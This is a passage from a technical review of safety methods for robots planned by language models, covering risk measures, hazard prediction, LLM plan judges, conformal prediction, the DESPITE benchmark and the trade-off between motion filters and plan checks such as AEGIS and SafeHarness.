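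A third plan shows where the chance constraint fails. Plan C has a 0.9% chance of burning the house down, which counts as 10,000.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | 50, with 2% probability | 2, with 50% probability | 10,000, with 0.9% probability |
| Expected harm | 1 | 1 | 90 |
| Probability of harm above 10 | 2% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Average of the worst 5% | 20 | 2 | 1,800 |

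Plan C meets the 1% limit because a chance constraint limits only how often harm exceeds the threshold, however large the excess. Conditional value at risk accounts for both frequency and severity by averaging harm over the worst share of outcomes, but someone has to choose that share. For example, over the worst 50% of outcomes, plans A and B tie again at 2.

For a harm H and a worst share q, a planner can calculate conditional value at risk as the smallest value, over all thresholds t, of

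t + E[max(H − t, 0)]/q.

With q = 0.05, the best threshold for plan A is t = 0, which gives 1/0.05 = 20. The best threshold for plan B is t = 2, which gives 2. The planner can search for the threshold and the plan together, so it doesn't have to sort every plan's outcomes first.

All three measures need probabilities, and the important ones are hard to estimate because they are small. If a planner simulates plan A 100 times, there is a 13% chance that the accident never occurs, and the planner would then score the plan as harmless on every measure. A language model can name the hazard without any simulation, but the planner would still lack the hazard's probability. CORE's guarantee, a chance constraint on a whole journey, depends on a measured detection rate for the same reason.

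### Predicting collisions

In *Safe Planner*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate one of these measures, expected harm, defining harm as the number of collisions. They had a simulated robot carry out skills such as picking up an object in many randomly arranged scenes. For each attempt, they counted how often the robot hit other objects and objects hit each other. They then trained a network to predict this count from an image of the scene and five views of the object to be handled.

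Training minimises squared error, and the prediction with the lowest average squared error is the mean, so the network learns the expected number of collisions. It would give the same score to a skill that always causes one collision and a skill that causes fifty collisions in 2% of attempts.

Before each decision, the network scores every combination of skill and object. Software turns the scores into a ranking in words, such as "the safest operator is to pick the bowl", because the researchers consider raw numbers hard for a vision-language model to interpret. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, then chooses the next skill. The ranking omits the size of the risk, so it doesn't show whether the safest skill will probably cause no collisions or five. It also doesn't indicate when every option is bad and the robot should stop.

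In simulation, the researchers tested three scenes at two levels of clutter, with 100 runs of each. The predictions reduced collisions by 20% to 46%, and task success changed by at most seven percentage points. They then used the same network on a real arm without retraining it. They gave the arm one point for each unrelated object it moved and two for each one it knocked over. Over ten runs at each of three levels of clutter, the average score fell from 2.0 to 0.2, from 4.2 to 1.0, and from 2.1 to 1.0.

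The best evidence for planning ahead comes from the most crowded table. Without the predictions, the arm reached straight for the target and failed in all ten runs. With them, the planner had the arm move the surrounding objects away first, and seven runs succeeded. A filter could have stopped the arm from hitting those objects, but it wouldn't have cleared a path.

Even so, the simulated runs averaged between 1.3 and 6.2 collisions, depending on the scene. That is a lot to leave to the final safeguard, and the count doesn't include collisions with people.

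### Hazards that nobody can see

The person behind the door is an example of a latent risk, a danger from something the robot hasn't observed. *Context-Aware LLM-Based Safe Control Against Latent Risks* (Luu, Ho and colleagues, 2024) uses a chain of language-model prompts to anticipate such dangers. One model describes what the cameras show, such as a parked school bus. The next infers what might be hidden, such as children, and another suggests a response, such as slowing down and keeping a distance. A final model writes this response as code, with a reward for progress and constraints of the form Φ(x, u; θ) ≥ 0, where θ contains numbers such as the required distance.

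The code goes to a model predictive controller, which uses a model of the robot's motion to find the best sequence of commands for the next short period, subject to the constraints. It sends the first command and then solves the problem again from the new state. The constraints apply to the robot's speed and its distance from the bus, which it can measure even though it can't see a hidden child. They cover only the controller's planning period. Unlike a barrier function, they don't make the safe set forward invariant unless there is a further condition on the robot's state at the end of that period.

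Luu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car driving in a straight line past a school bus, teenagers on the pavement, or adults. The car kept further from people than a controller that reacted only to visible hazards. It also arrived sooner than a controller that always assumed the worst, because it didn't slow down for adults. The car's caution therefore depends on which people GPT-4 rates as unpredictable, and the car makes no extra allowance for an adult who steps into the road.

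In the simulation, the hidden person stepped out half the time. Children run out from behind buses far less often, so the test doesn't show whether slowing down is worthwhile at realistic rates. The answer depends on the risk measure, since slowing down hardly changes the average trip but greatly improves the worst ones.

The way the system tunes its constraints is a more serious concern. After a failed simulation, a language model explains the failure and revises the code. Gradient descent then adjusts the numbers in θ to improve a score. In one test, a simulated arm had to push a box at 0.5 m/s, and the tuning adjusted the maximum contact force until the box moved at that speed. The researchers call this number a safe contact threshold, but the tuning set it for performance. The car's score depends only on its final distance from the target, so nothing in the score, as written, would stop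 the tuning from reducing the distance the car keeps from the bus. Limits that exist for safety should stay fixed during this kind of tuning.

### SAFER

*Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics* (Khan, Andrev and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model to find hazards. In its system, SAFER, a planning model writes a sequence of actions for one or more robots. A safety model reviews the plan using a list of safety rules and points out problems, such as two robots working in the same space or an arm that grasps an object and never puts it down. The planning model then revises the plan. The roles are separate because, in a long task, the record of earlier steps and the safety rules would have to share the limited space of a single prompt. A third model, the judge, checks the finished plan against 15 criteria and counts the violations.

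The safety model also writes constraints for each robot in plain English, and a parser turns them into barrier functions. This step connects the plan to the robot's motion, which the plan checkers in the previous section did not do. For "Robot 1 must not collide with table A", the parser looks up the table's position and size and draws a fixed polygon around it. For "must stay away from users", it creates a zone that moves with each person and can vary in size with that person's access level.

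The robot arms take forces and torques as commands, which change acceleration. The filter can't set the rate of change of h directly, so it constrains the second derivative:

ḧ + k₂ḣ + k₁h ≥ 0.

With k₁ = k₂ = 4, for example, a robot 0.4 m from the boundary and approaching it at 0.8 m/s must decelerate at 1.6 m/s² or more. With these constants, the invariance proof also requires the robot's initial speed towards the boundary to be at most 2h per second, which is 0.8 m/s at 0.4 m.

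Khan and colleagues tested the planning part on 40 tasks from COHERENT, a benchmark for teams of different kinds of robots. They chose eight tasks from each of its five scenes, and each task needed one, two or three robots. They report that SAFER reduced safety violations by 47% with GPT-4o and by 77.5% with DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

Both percentages use the same baseline, GPT-4o without SAFER, so only the 47% isolates the effect of SAFER. The second percentage also includes the effect of switching to DeepSeek-R1. Averaged over the scenes, plans had 18.3 violations with SAFER and GPT-4o, and 7.8 with SAFER and DeepSeek-R1, so changing the model removed 57% of the remaining violations. Khan and colleagues don't report how DeepSeek-R1 performs without SAFER, so SAFER might have reduced its violations by a lot or hardly at all.

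The remaining counts are also surprisingly high. With GPT-4o, the plans averaged about 15 steps, so the judge found more than one violation per step after the safety review. Either the plans were still very unsafe or the judge objected to many things that don't matter. The researchers didn't compare the judge's counts with human judgement.

They also ran SAFER on two robot arms, one of them on a wheeled base, which together put a spray can in a box. A motion-capture system tracked the objects and the people. When a person came close, the mobile robot drew back its arm, and the robots finished the task. The researchers report no values of h, no distances to the person, and no count of how often the filter changed a command. The demonstration therefore shows that the parts work together, but not how well the barriers held or whether the planning model's foresight reduced the robots' need for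 them.

### How reliable language-model judges are

Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *PROTEA* on whether a language model can judge plans. They took 750 ordinary household plans and inserted harmful behaviour into them, such as pouring detergent into a glass and later emptying the glass into the coffee maker. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. Six language models then judged whether each plan was malicious.

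When the models read a whole plan at once, at least 90% of the plans they flagged were harmful. The share of harmful plans they found varied much more, from 95.5% for Grok-3-mini and 94.0% for GPT-4o-mini to 53.2% for Mixtral-8x22B and 50.7% for Phi-4. Size doesn't explain the difference, because Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, found fewer harmful plans than some smaller models. All the models had the most trouble with plans that involved throwing away something valuable, such as keys or a phone.

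Altaweel and colleagues expected better results from judging each step separately while a second query tracked the state of the room. This helped the weaker models find more of the harmful plans. For three stronger models, the main effect was more false alarms. The share of flagged plans that were harmful fell from 92.9% to 68.9% for Grok-3-mini, from 96.3% to 75.4% for GPT-OSS-120B, and from 90.2% to 80.7% for GPT-4o-mini. The models flagged a robot for walking towards a bin, turning on a second light, or throwing away clean towels. A judge that flags waste and repetition could also explain SAFER's high counts.

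False alarms would be more of a problem in a real home, where nearly all plans are harmless. Suppose one plan in a thousand is harmful, and a judge catches 95% of harmful plans but also flags 5% of harmless ones. About 50 of every 51 alarms would be false, and a household would soon ignore them.

The study tested sabotage rather than unintentional planning mistakes, which may be easier or harder to notice. Each judge saw each plan only once, so the results don't show whether a judge would give the same answer twice.

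Another problem is that the measured improvement can be too large when one language model reviews a plan and a similar one grades the result. Suppose a plan contains 20 violations, and both models can recognise only the same 10. The reviewer has those 10 removed, so the grader's count falls from 10 to zero, a 100% reduction, even though 10 violations remain. SAFER's 47% reduction could be too high for this reason, and only a separate check, by people or ordinary software, could show whether it is.

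### Training on verified plans

In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a language-model planner on the results of checks made by ordinary software. They wrote safety rules for four standard types of planning problem: stacking blocks, loading a ferry, carrying objects with grippers, and tightening nuts. One rule, for example, forbids overloading the ferry. A conventional planner solved 1,000 problems of each type, and a validator confirmed that every solution reached the goal without breaking a rule.

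Training has two stages. First, the language model learns to reproduce verified plans for half the problems. For the other half, it writes several plans for each problem, and the validator places each plan in one of five categories. From worst to best, these are:

- the software can't read the plan
- it breaks a safety rule
- it contains an action that is impossible at that point
- it is safe but doesn't reach the goal
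- it succeeds.

Each category has its own range of rewards, and the ranges don't overlap. A plan that breaks a safety rule on its last step therefore gets a lower reward than one that fails harmlessly on its first step. For rule violations and impossible actions, the reward rises within the range with the number of steps before the first error. If the reference solution has ten steps and the error comes at the sixth, the reward is 60% of the way up the range. Dividing by the length of the reference solution stops the model from raising its score by writing shorter plans.

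The training then makes plans with an above-average reward more likely. If four plans for one problem earn 0, 0, 0.4 and 1, their average is 0.35, so the model shifts strongly towards the fourth plan and slightly towards the third.

Qwen3-14B, the largest model that Fan and colleagues trained, solved at most 2% of the test problems of any type before training. It solved 70% to 100% after the first stage of training and 88% to 100% after the second. At most 10% of its plans broke a safety rule after the first stage, and at most 2% did after the second. There were only 50 test problems of each type, so even zero violations is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%. The validator also stops at a plan's first error, so it can miss a violation that comes after an impossible action.

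Fan and colleagues then connected the model to a checker that sends faulty plans back for another attempt. The untrained model averaged 4.13 attempts per problem and succeeded in 25.0% of cases, while the trained one averaged 1.16 attempts and succeeded in 97.5%. This is direct evidence that a better-trained planner needs its safeguard less often. The checker still raised the trained model's success rate from 95.5% to 97.5%.

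The result is narrower than the paper's claim of generalisation across domains. The test problems were new, but they belonged to the four types the model had trained on, and the prompt stated the safety rules. The model learned to follow stated rules in familiar types of problem, but the tests don't show that it would notice a hazard the prompt left out. Rewording the same problems in everyday language also lowered the average success rate from 95.5% to 84.0% and raised the share of plans that broke a safety rule from 0.5% to 4.0%.

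### Deciding when to ask

A planner can also reduce risk by asking the user when it would otherwise have to guess, though asking too often is a nuisance. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for deciding when to ask. It uses a model's confidence, which may be badly calibrated, to build a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

The method needs a calibration set of past requests with known right answers. Each request's score is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right answer, so a high score means the model did badly. With the scores in ascending order, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration requests and ε is the permitted error rate. For a new request, the prediction set contains every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the prediction set contains exactly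 one answer, the robot acts on it. Otherwise, it asks.

With 99 examples and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. If that score is 0.8, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.2. Suppose a user tells the robot to put a pan away, and the model gives the cupboard a probability of 0.55, the oven 0.30 and the dishwasher 0.15. The set contains the cupboard and the oven, so the robot asks which one the user means.

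The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new request is of the same kind as the calibration requests, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces large sets, so the robot asks for help very often.

Recent work aims to keep the guarantee while asking for help less often. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies the method to a vision-language model that checks possible actions before the robot chooses one. Its score penalises the model for leaving out any suitable option, so that the robot asks about all of them instead of guessing what the user wants. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the planner to produce smaller sets, so it needed help less often. *ENCP* (2026) applies the method to robots that navigate by camera images and verbal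 instructions.

The guarantee weakens when conditions change, for example when requests from a new household differ from those in the calibration set. It also applies to one decision at a time, so the risk accumulates over a task, as it does with a chance constraint on single moments. Keeping the total risk over ten decisions to at most 5% would require an error rate of 0.5% per decision and at least 199 calibration examples. Calibrating on complete tasks avoids this problem, but complete tasks take longer to collect.

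A larger limitation is that these methods usually define the right answer as the one the user intended. If a user clearly intends something dangerous, such as leaving a hot pan where a child can reach it, the robot would have no reason to ask. The methods also count all mistakes equally, because they limit how often the robot misunderstands without accounting for how bad the result is. A chance constraint has the same limitation, since it only limits how often harm occurs.

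### Whether better planners avoid danger

All these methods add something to a language model, and the additions would matter less if newer models avoided danger without help. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues tested whether they do in April 2026 with DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 planning tasks.

Each task describes a situation, a goal and the available actions. The description includes facts that suggest a danger, such as a child near the table, but doesn't say which actions are dangerous. A separate software checker stores that information as conditions on actions. For example, putting a knife on the table adds one to a danger count if a child is near the table. A plan is safe if it reaches the goal and the count stays at zero, as when the robot puts the knife in a drawer and closes it. The checker gives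 the same plan the same verdict every time, which avoids the problems with language-model judges.

Zhang and colleagues tested 23 models on the 1,044 tasks that a panel of seven models had found hardest. Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4% of tasks, but about 28% of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting did best, but nearly one in five of its workable plans was still dangerous. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced workable plans for 93.0% of tasks, but fewer than half of those plans were safe.

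The researchers also ran every plan in a relaxed simulation, where any action is possible in any state, to separate poor planning from failure to avoid danger. They call the share of plans that trigger no danger in this simulation "safety intention". Among 18 open-source models, a tenfold increase in size raised the share of workable plans by 26.8 percentage points but safety intention by only 4.5. Larger models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked.

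The relaxed simulation may overstate how well weak models avoid danger, because a plan can be counted as safe when it accidentally leaves out the dangerous step. For Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, 52.0% of all plans avoided danger, but only 41.2% of the workable ones did. If small models gain even more from incomplete plans, the 4.5 points somewhat understate how fast awareness of danger improves with size. However, the researchers inspected 50 plans by hand and agreed with the automatic label every time.

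The comparison among the strongest planners doesn't depend on this measure, because nearly all their plans worked, and their safety still differed widely. DeepSeek-V3.2 with extended reasoning planned almost as reliably as GPT-5, but only 56.7% of its workable plans were safe, compared with 81.4% for GPT-5. Better planning therefore doesn't automatically make a model better at avoiding danger. GPT-5 and two versions of Gemini, all proprietary reasoning models, did clearly better than the rest. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models' training explains this, but the companies don't publish enough detail to confirm it.

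Safety got worse when the researchers added up to 64 irrelevant actions to 50 tasks. GPT-5-mini still planned almost perfectly, but the share of its plans that were safe fell by 22.9 percentage points. A robot in a real kitchen has far more irrelevant actions to choose from than a task description includes.

These percentages aren't accident rates, because the researchers chose the tasks for their difficulty and some of the labels are debatable. In one example, the plan labeled dangerous pours cleaning fluid onto a cloth before wiping a television, and the plan labeled safe sprays the fluid directly onto the screen. A soaked cloth can drip, but the usual household advice is to keep spray off the screen. A checker can give the same verdict every time and still be repeating a doubtful label.

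The proprietary models also date from November 2025 or earlier. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues found that newer models recognise more hazards, but they asked the models to look for hazards, whereas DESPITE leaves a model to consider danger while it plans. Khan and colleagues observed the same difference in their tests, where models without explicit safety instructions wrote quick plans that missed safety details. Asking about hazards takes little effort, so a planner should always do it, but it then has to change the plan to account for any hazard the answer names.

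Many of the dangerous plans in DESPITE would get past a motion filter, as the blocked fire exit would. In one, a delivery robot interrupts a church service. Models had particular trouble with social dangers like this, which made up 18.4% of the tasks that every panel model completed safely and 40.0% of those that none completed safely. Unless someone has written a rule for such a case, the only safeguard is the planner's own judgement.

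## When the filter and the plan conflict

After a filter stops a dangerous motion, the robot still has a task to finish, and researchers disagree about how it should continue. Some hold that correcting the command is enough, because the planner or policy will get a new observation a moment later and continue from the new position. Others hold that a blocked command is a sign of a bad plan, and that the robot will make no progress until the plan changes.

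### Deadlock

In a deadlock, the planner keeps commanding a motion that the filter blocks, and the robot stands still. This can happen even with plenty of free space, because the filter makes only the smallest change that keeps the robot safe.

Suppose a gripper moves straight towards a bowl, and a book stands upright between them. Near the book, the filter removes the part of the command that points into the book and leaves the sideways part. The gripper slides along the edge of the safe set in whichever direction brings it closer to the bowl, and stops where neither direction would.

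Whether the gripper gets stuck in front of the book depends on the shape of the forbidden region. If we treat the gripper as a point and the region as an ellipsoid, the outcome depends on R, the radius of curvature of the near side, and L, the distance from there to the bowl. When the gripper slides a small distance s sideways, the curve of the surface lets it move forward by about s²/2R, but the sideways offset adds about s²/2L to its distance from the bowl. If R is smaller than L, as with a slim bottle, the gripper gets closer to the bowl and slips round. If R is larger, every sideways step takes it further away, so it stays put. An ellipsoid that extends 12 cm to either side of its centre and is 3 cm deep on each side has R = 12²/3 = 48 cm, enough to trap a gripper whose target lies 20 cm beyond the near face. To get past, the gripper would have to move away from the bowl for a while,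 but the smallest correction to "move towards the bowl" never produces that motion.

*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) attributes deadlock to the filter enforcing safety only for the current step. The filter can therefore let the robot enter a position from which it has no safe way forward.

Vision-language-action models do more than head for a fixed point, but they have a similar problem because their input contains no information about the filter. In simulations in *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), the filter sometimes pushed the policy off its path, and the policy then tried to pick up an object that the filter kept it from touching. A correction can also move the robot into a position that is rare in the training data. *VLSA* describes arms that the filter had pushed unusually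 high above the table, where the policy sometimes behaved erratically and failed to return to the task.

A stationary robot is at least still inside its safe set. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a filter that instead sends the policy's original command when no command satisfies all the constraints. The robot then follows the plan without the filter's safety guarantee.

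### SafeLIBERO and AEGIS

Most of the evidence on this dispute comes from SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark that *VLSA* introduced in 2025 together with its safety filter, AEGIS. SafeLIBERO takes 16 robot-arm tasks from an existing benchmark, LIBERO, and adds an obstacle to each, such as a wine bottle, a moka pot or a book. Each task has a Level I version, with the obstacle close to the object the robot has to pick up, and a Level II version, with the obstacle in the path of the robot's movement. Each of the 32 resulting scenarios has 50 random arrangements, for a total of 1,600 episodes.

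The tasks form four suites of four. The Spatial, Goal and Object suites have one goal per task, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Most tasks in the Long suite have two, such as putting a mug on a plate and a chocolate pudding to the right of the plate. The collision-avoidance rate is the share of episodes in which the robot disturbs no obstacle, and the official evaluator counts a movement of more than 1 mm as a disturbance. A collision doesn't end the episode, so a robot can knock over an obstacle and still complete the task.

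AEGIS filters the commands of π0.5, a vision-language-action model. At the start, a vision-language model uses the instruction and an image of the scene to identify the one object most likely to get in the way. A detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras capture it as a cloud of points. Software discards the 20% of points furthest from the centre, keeps the largest remaining cluster, and encloses it in the smallest ellipsoid that fits. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper.

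The filter uses a plane between the two ellipsoids that touches the gripper's ellipsoid. The barrier function h is the distance from this plane to the obstacle's ellipsoid, so the two ellipsoids can't overlap while h is positive. In each step, the quadratic program solves for both the command and the plane's rotation, which keeps the filter from being overly cautious. The calculation takes 0.36 milliseconds. With α(h) = 10h, the filter doesn't correct a gripper moving straight at the obstacle at 0.2 m/s until the gap is down to 2 cm.

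AEGIS comes with a theorem that the gripper never collides with the obstacle if the gripper starts in a safe position, the system has correctly assessed the danger, the point filtering is precise, and one ellipsoid strictly encloses the whole obstacle and the other the whole gripper. The proof uses the invariance argument from the first section and the fact that if two ellipsoids don't overlap, neither do the things inside them.

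On SafeLIBERO, π0.5 completed 57.8% of tasks and avoided collisions in 17.1% of episodes without a filter. With the AEGIS filter, it completed 67.5% of tasks and avoided collisions in 68.9% of episodes. The filter improved task completion on average, mainly because collisions cause failures. A robot that knocks over a carton may no longer be able to see or reach its target. In a test that left out rotation, on one Object task with the obstacle beside the target, π0.5 failed all 50 episodes without AEGIS and succeeded in 74% with it.

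On the Long suite, however, AEGIS lowered success in one of three comparisons. In that comparison, the bare policy completed 54.3% of tasks and AEGIS only 46.3%. When the researchers let the policy control only the gripper's position and not its rotation, AEGIS raised success from 35.8% to 43.8%. Wilkinson and colleagues later reran AEGIS's code under a modified protocol and measured 45.0% with the filter and 39.5% without it, a difference small enough to be chance. People who think the plan must change often cite the first comparison, since two goals mean more corrections and more chances to end up somewhere unfamiliar. The claim that repeated corrections do more harm than good is plausible but not established.

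### How a theorem of no collision fits with 68.9%

The robot disturbed an obstacle in 31.1% of episodes. This can happen in several ways even if the proof is correct, because the theorem applies only when its conditions hold, while the collision-avoidance rate includes every episode, whether or not they held.

The vision-language model may name the wrong object, or the detector may put it in the wrong place. The ellipsoid may also be too small. Discarding the outermost fifth of the points removes stray measurements, but on a tall bottle it also removes points at the top of the neck and the base. The theorem requires the ellipsoid to enclose the bottle, and an ellipsoid that encloses only the remaining points may not. The theorem also covers only the gripper, so the forearm or an object in the gripper can hit the bottle while h stays positive.

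*VLSA* attributes the remaining collisions primarily to perception. The rerun by Wilkinson and colleagues suggests that choosing the wrong obstacle accounts for only a small part of them. They gave AEGIS the correct obstacle in every scene, and it still avoided collisions in only 73.0% of episodes. That rate isn't strictly comparable with the one in *VLSA*, because they also changed how collisions were counted and how often the controller ran. But the collisions that occurred even with the correct obstacle must have another cause, either the obstacle's measured shape or the parts of the robot that the barrier leaves out.

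The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the robot will complete any task, since an arm that never moves satisfies it. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), which proposes another filter for these models, therefore uses the safe success rate as its main measure. This is the share of episodes in which the robot completes the task and disturbs no obstacle. *VLSA* doesn't report this rate, but its average success and avoidance rates imply a value between 36.4% and 67.5%, depending on how often the two coincided. Wilkinson and colleagues measured 54.4% for AEGIS in their rerun.

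### SafeHarness

*SAFEHARNESS* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) argues for changing the plan, because a filter can block a motion but can't propose a better one, such as a different route or a grasp from the other side. The paper's robot is run by a coding agent. The tools and checks around the language model, called the harness, determine which motions the agent may carry out.

The harness splits a task into phases, each consisting of a route through free space followed by a contact, such as a grasp or a release. For the route, a segmentation model draws boxes around the target and the obstacle, and the language model proposes waypoints that should end at the target without crossing the obstacle's box. Ordinary software outside the language model then rejects any route on which the gripper, or an object in it, passes within 12 cm of the obstacle or less than 5 cm above it. After a rejection,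 the language model must propose another route, and the arm doesn't move until a route passes this check.

The same check applies to each segment as the arm moves. If the arm gets closer to the obstacle than planned, or stalls more than 3 cm short of a waypoint, it halts and the agent replans from there. The agent also replans after each grasp, because an arm holding a carton needs more room than an empty one.

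The route ends just above the target, and a separate check covers the descent. If the gripper's outline at the target would come within 2 cm of the obstacle, the harness chooses the approach direction furthest from the obstacle. If no direction leaves enough room, it turns the gripper so its fingers open alongside the obstacle instead of towards it, and lowers any held object straight down. A trained vision-language-action model takes over for the last 3 cm.

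In one example, the robot has to put a carton of orange juice in a basket without touching a wine bottle. Without the harness, the agent mentions the bottle in its reasoning but then drives the gripper through it. With the harness, it goes around the bottle to reach the juice, then moves directly to the basket because nothing is in the way.

| | Task success | Collision avoidance | Safe success | Task success, Long suite |
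|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 57.8% | 17.1% | not reported | 54.3% |
| π0.5 with AEGIS | 67.5% | 68.9% | not reported | 46.3% |
| SafeHarness, GPT-5.5 | 78.8% | 86.9% | 73.1% | 75.0% |
| SafeHarness, GPT-6 Astra | 81.2% | 91.9% | 78.1% | 77.5% |

AEGIS completed more tasks in the Goal suite, 82.8% against 78.8% for SafeHarness with GPT-6 Astra. SafeHarness did better on both measures in the other three suites.

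### Whether the scores are comparable

Xu and colleagues apparently copied the first two rows from *VLSA* instead of running those systems again. All the figures for each suite match to the last digit. They ran only 80 episodes per suite, so their own scores can only be multiples of 1.25%. The 59.3% they report for π0.5 on the Spatial suite is possible with the 400 episodes that *VLSA* used, but not with 80. For OpenVLA-OFT, another baseline, *VLSA* gives an average avoidance rate of 5.7%, although its four suite scores average 11.3%. Xu and colleagues report the same four scores with the corrected average.

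The comparison copies published results, which is common practice, but the step limits differ. *VLSA* stopped each episode after 300 steps, or 550 in the Long suite, while SafeHarness had 900. SafeHarness's successful runs took about 400 steps on average, and about 700 in the Long suite, so many of them would have counted as failures under the older limits. Some of its 13.7-point lead in task success may therefore come from extra time. The 23-point lead in avoidance is harder to explain this way, because a longer episode gives the robot more chances to hit something.

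SafeHarness also uses a different planner from AEGIS. It replaces π0.5 with a large language model, a library of skills and a trained policy for the last few centimetres, so its lead over AEGIS reflects both the new planner and the checks.

SafeHarness's higher score doesn't prove that it is safe either. Xu and colleagues describe an approved route as having only a "limited guarantee", since the software tests a single condition on an approximately measured scene. SafeHarness depends on cameras, as AEGIS does, and has the added problem that a trained policy makes the final approach with no barrier to constrain it. An avoidance rate of 91.9% means that the robot disturbed an obstacle in 26 of 320 episodes. Nobody can predict which episodes those will be, whereas AEGIS's theorem at least states the conditions under which its gripper is safe.

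The real robot did somewhat worse. In 40 trials with two obstacles each, SafeHarness with GPT-5.5 completed the task in 65.0% and avoided collisions in 82.5%. Without the harness, the same model completed the task in 27.5% and avoided collisions in 45.0%. With so few trials, the true avoidance rate with the harness could be anywhere from about 67% to 93%. The trials on this robot did not include AEGIS.

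### The agent without its checks

The best evidence for SafeHarness comes from tests in which Xu and colleagues removed parts of the harness but kept the agent, scenes and step limit the same. The table shows the safe success rate for each test over 320 episodes.

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 22.2% | 30.9% |
| With skills | 31.3% | 18.8% |
| With skills and the contact check | 41.3% | 39.4% |
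| With skills and the route check | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| With skills and both checks | 73.1% | 78.1% |

Every version of the prompt forbade the agent to touch the obstacle. The checks still raised GPT-6 Astra's safe success rate from 18.8% to 78.1%, with most of the gain coming from the route check. This is good evidence that changing the plan works and that a written rule is a poor substitute for doing so.

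GPT-6 Astra's low score with skills is surprising, because it is newer than GPT-5.5 and did better when neither used skills. Xu and colleagues explain that the skills come from scenes without obstacles. When a stored skill fits the task, the agent replays it instead of adapting it. At Level I, where the obstacle stands beside the target, adding skills lowered GPT-6 Astra's avoidance rate from 50.6% to 19.4% and GPT-5.5's from 43.1% to 18.1%.

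That explains the harm skills do at Level I, but not the difference between the two models. With skills, their safe success rates were almost equal at Level I, 11.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 13.1% for GPT-5.5, but at Level II they were 25.6% and 49.4%. Stored skills rarely cover that part of the motion, so GPT-6 Astra must have planned it badly for some other reason, which the paper doesn't identify. The result shows that a newer model isn't automatically safer in a given system, though not that GPT-6 Astra is worse at avoiding obstacles in general.

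Xu and colleagues also suspect that the agent loses track of the rule as the conversation grows. The rule appears near the beginning, and an episode can run to hundreds of steps and tens of thousands of tokens. This explanation fits earlier research on long prompts, but Xu and colleagues didn't test it by varying the length of the conversation. The harness avoids the problem by storing the obstacle's box outside the conversation.

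### What the filter's defenders can reply

Newer filters can keep a robot from hitting obstacles as well as a plan check can, at least in simulation, which weakens part of the case against correcting commands. Wilkinson and colleagues built a filter that protects the whole arm and any held object, and it avoided collisions in 91.2% of episodes, about the same as SafeHarness. *WBAG* (Zhen, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports 97.4% for a similar filter, using an evaluator that monitors every object unrelated to the task.

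Robots with these filters still often fail to finish the task. Safe success was 52.1% with the filter from Wilkinson and colleagues and 59.4% with the one from Zhen and colleagues, compared with 78.1% for SafeHarness. In the Object suite, the Wilkinson filter raised safe success from 20.8% to 38.2% but lowered task success from 49.5% to 39.0%. Wilkinson and colleagues say that some failures happened because the robot needed a long detour while the policy's immediate aim was unsafe, as in the example of the gripper in front of the book.

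English and colleagues answer this by moving the barrier into the policy. π0.5 produces actions by flow matching, which starts from random numbers and turns them into a chunk of ten actions over ten rounds of refinement. After each round, their software adds up the planned movements to predict where the gripper will be after each action. It then requires

Bⱼ ≥ (1 − γ)Bⱼ₋₁ for j = 1 to 10,

where Bⱼ is the clearance after action j, less a margin of 1 cm. With γ = 0.9, clearance may shrink to no less than a tenth of its previous value in one step. If the chunk breaks this rule anywhere, the software finds the smallest correction to all ten actions together, and the network continues refining from the corrected version.

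The correction can therefore start early. Suppose the gripper has to be 4 cm further to the left by the eighth action. A filter that reacts only at the eighth must shift that action by the full 4 cm, a squared distance of 4² = 16. If the correction is spread evenly, each action shifts by 0.5 cm and the squared distances add up to 8 × 0.5² = 2, so the software favors spreading it. The network can also adjust the rest of the motion, which it can't do when the filter runs after the policy.

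English and colleagues report 82.8% collision avoidance and 81.6% task success, compared with 77.9% and 68.1% for AEGIS on the version of the test without rotation. In the Long suite, task success rose from 43.8% to 76.8%, as one would expect if corrections made after generation disrupt the policy and corrections made during generation don't.

The comparison has weaknesses, though. The baseline figures match those in *VLSA*, so they are probably copied too. English and colleagues took the obstacles' positions from the simulator, while AEGIS had to find them with cameras. Their episodes must also have had a higher step limit, because one Object task took 484 steps on average and *VLSA* stopped episodes at 300. The method also looks only ten actions ahead, or half a second at the benchmark's 20 actions per second. At 0.2 m/s the robot moves 10 cm in that time, which is enough to start round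 a bottle early but not to plan a way round a large box.

Park, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*, keep the filter after the policy and give it a route. If the policy's next actions would run into the obstacle's ellipsoid, software draws one route to the left and one to the right, each with a point for starting the detour, a point for ending it and a point for rejoining the original path. It scores both for clearance, progress, length and deviation from the policy's path. The quadratic program then minimises

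‖u − u_policy‖² + λ‖u − u_route‖²,

subject to the barrier condition as before (the first term also weights the parts of the command differently). The second term pulls the gripper towards the next point on the better route. It supplies the sideways motion that an ordinary filter lacks, and because it is only a preference, it can't override the barrier.

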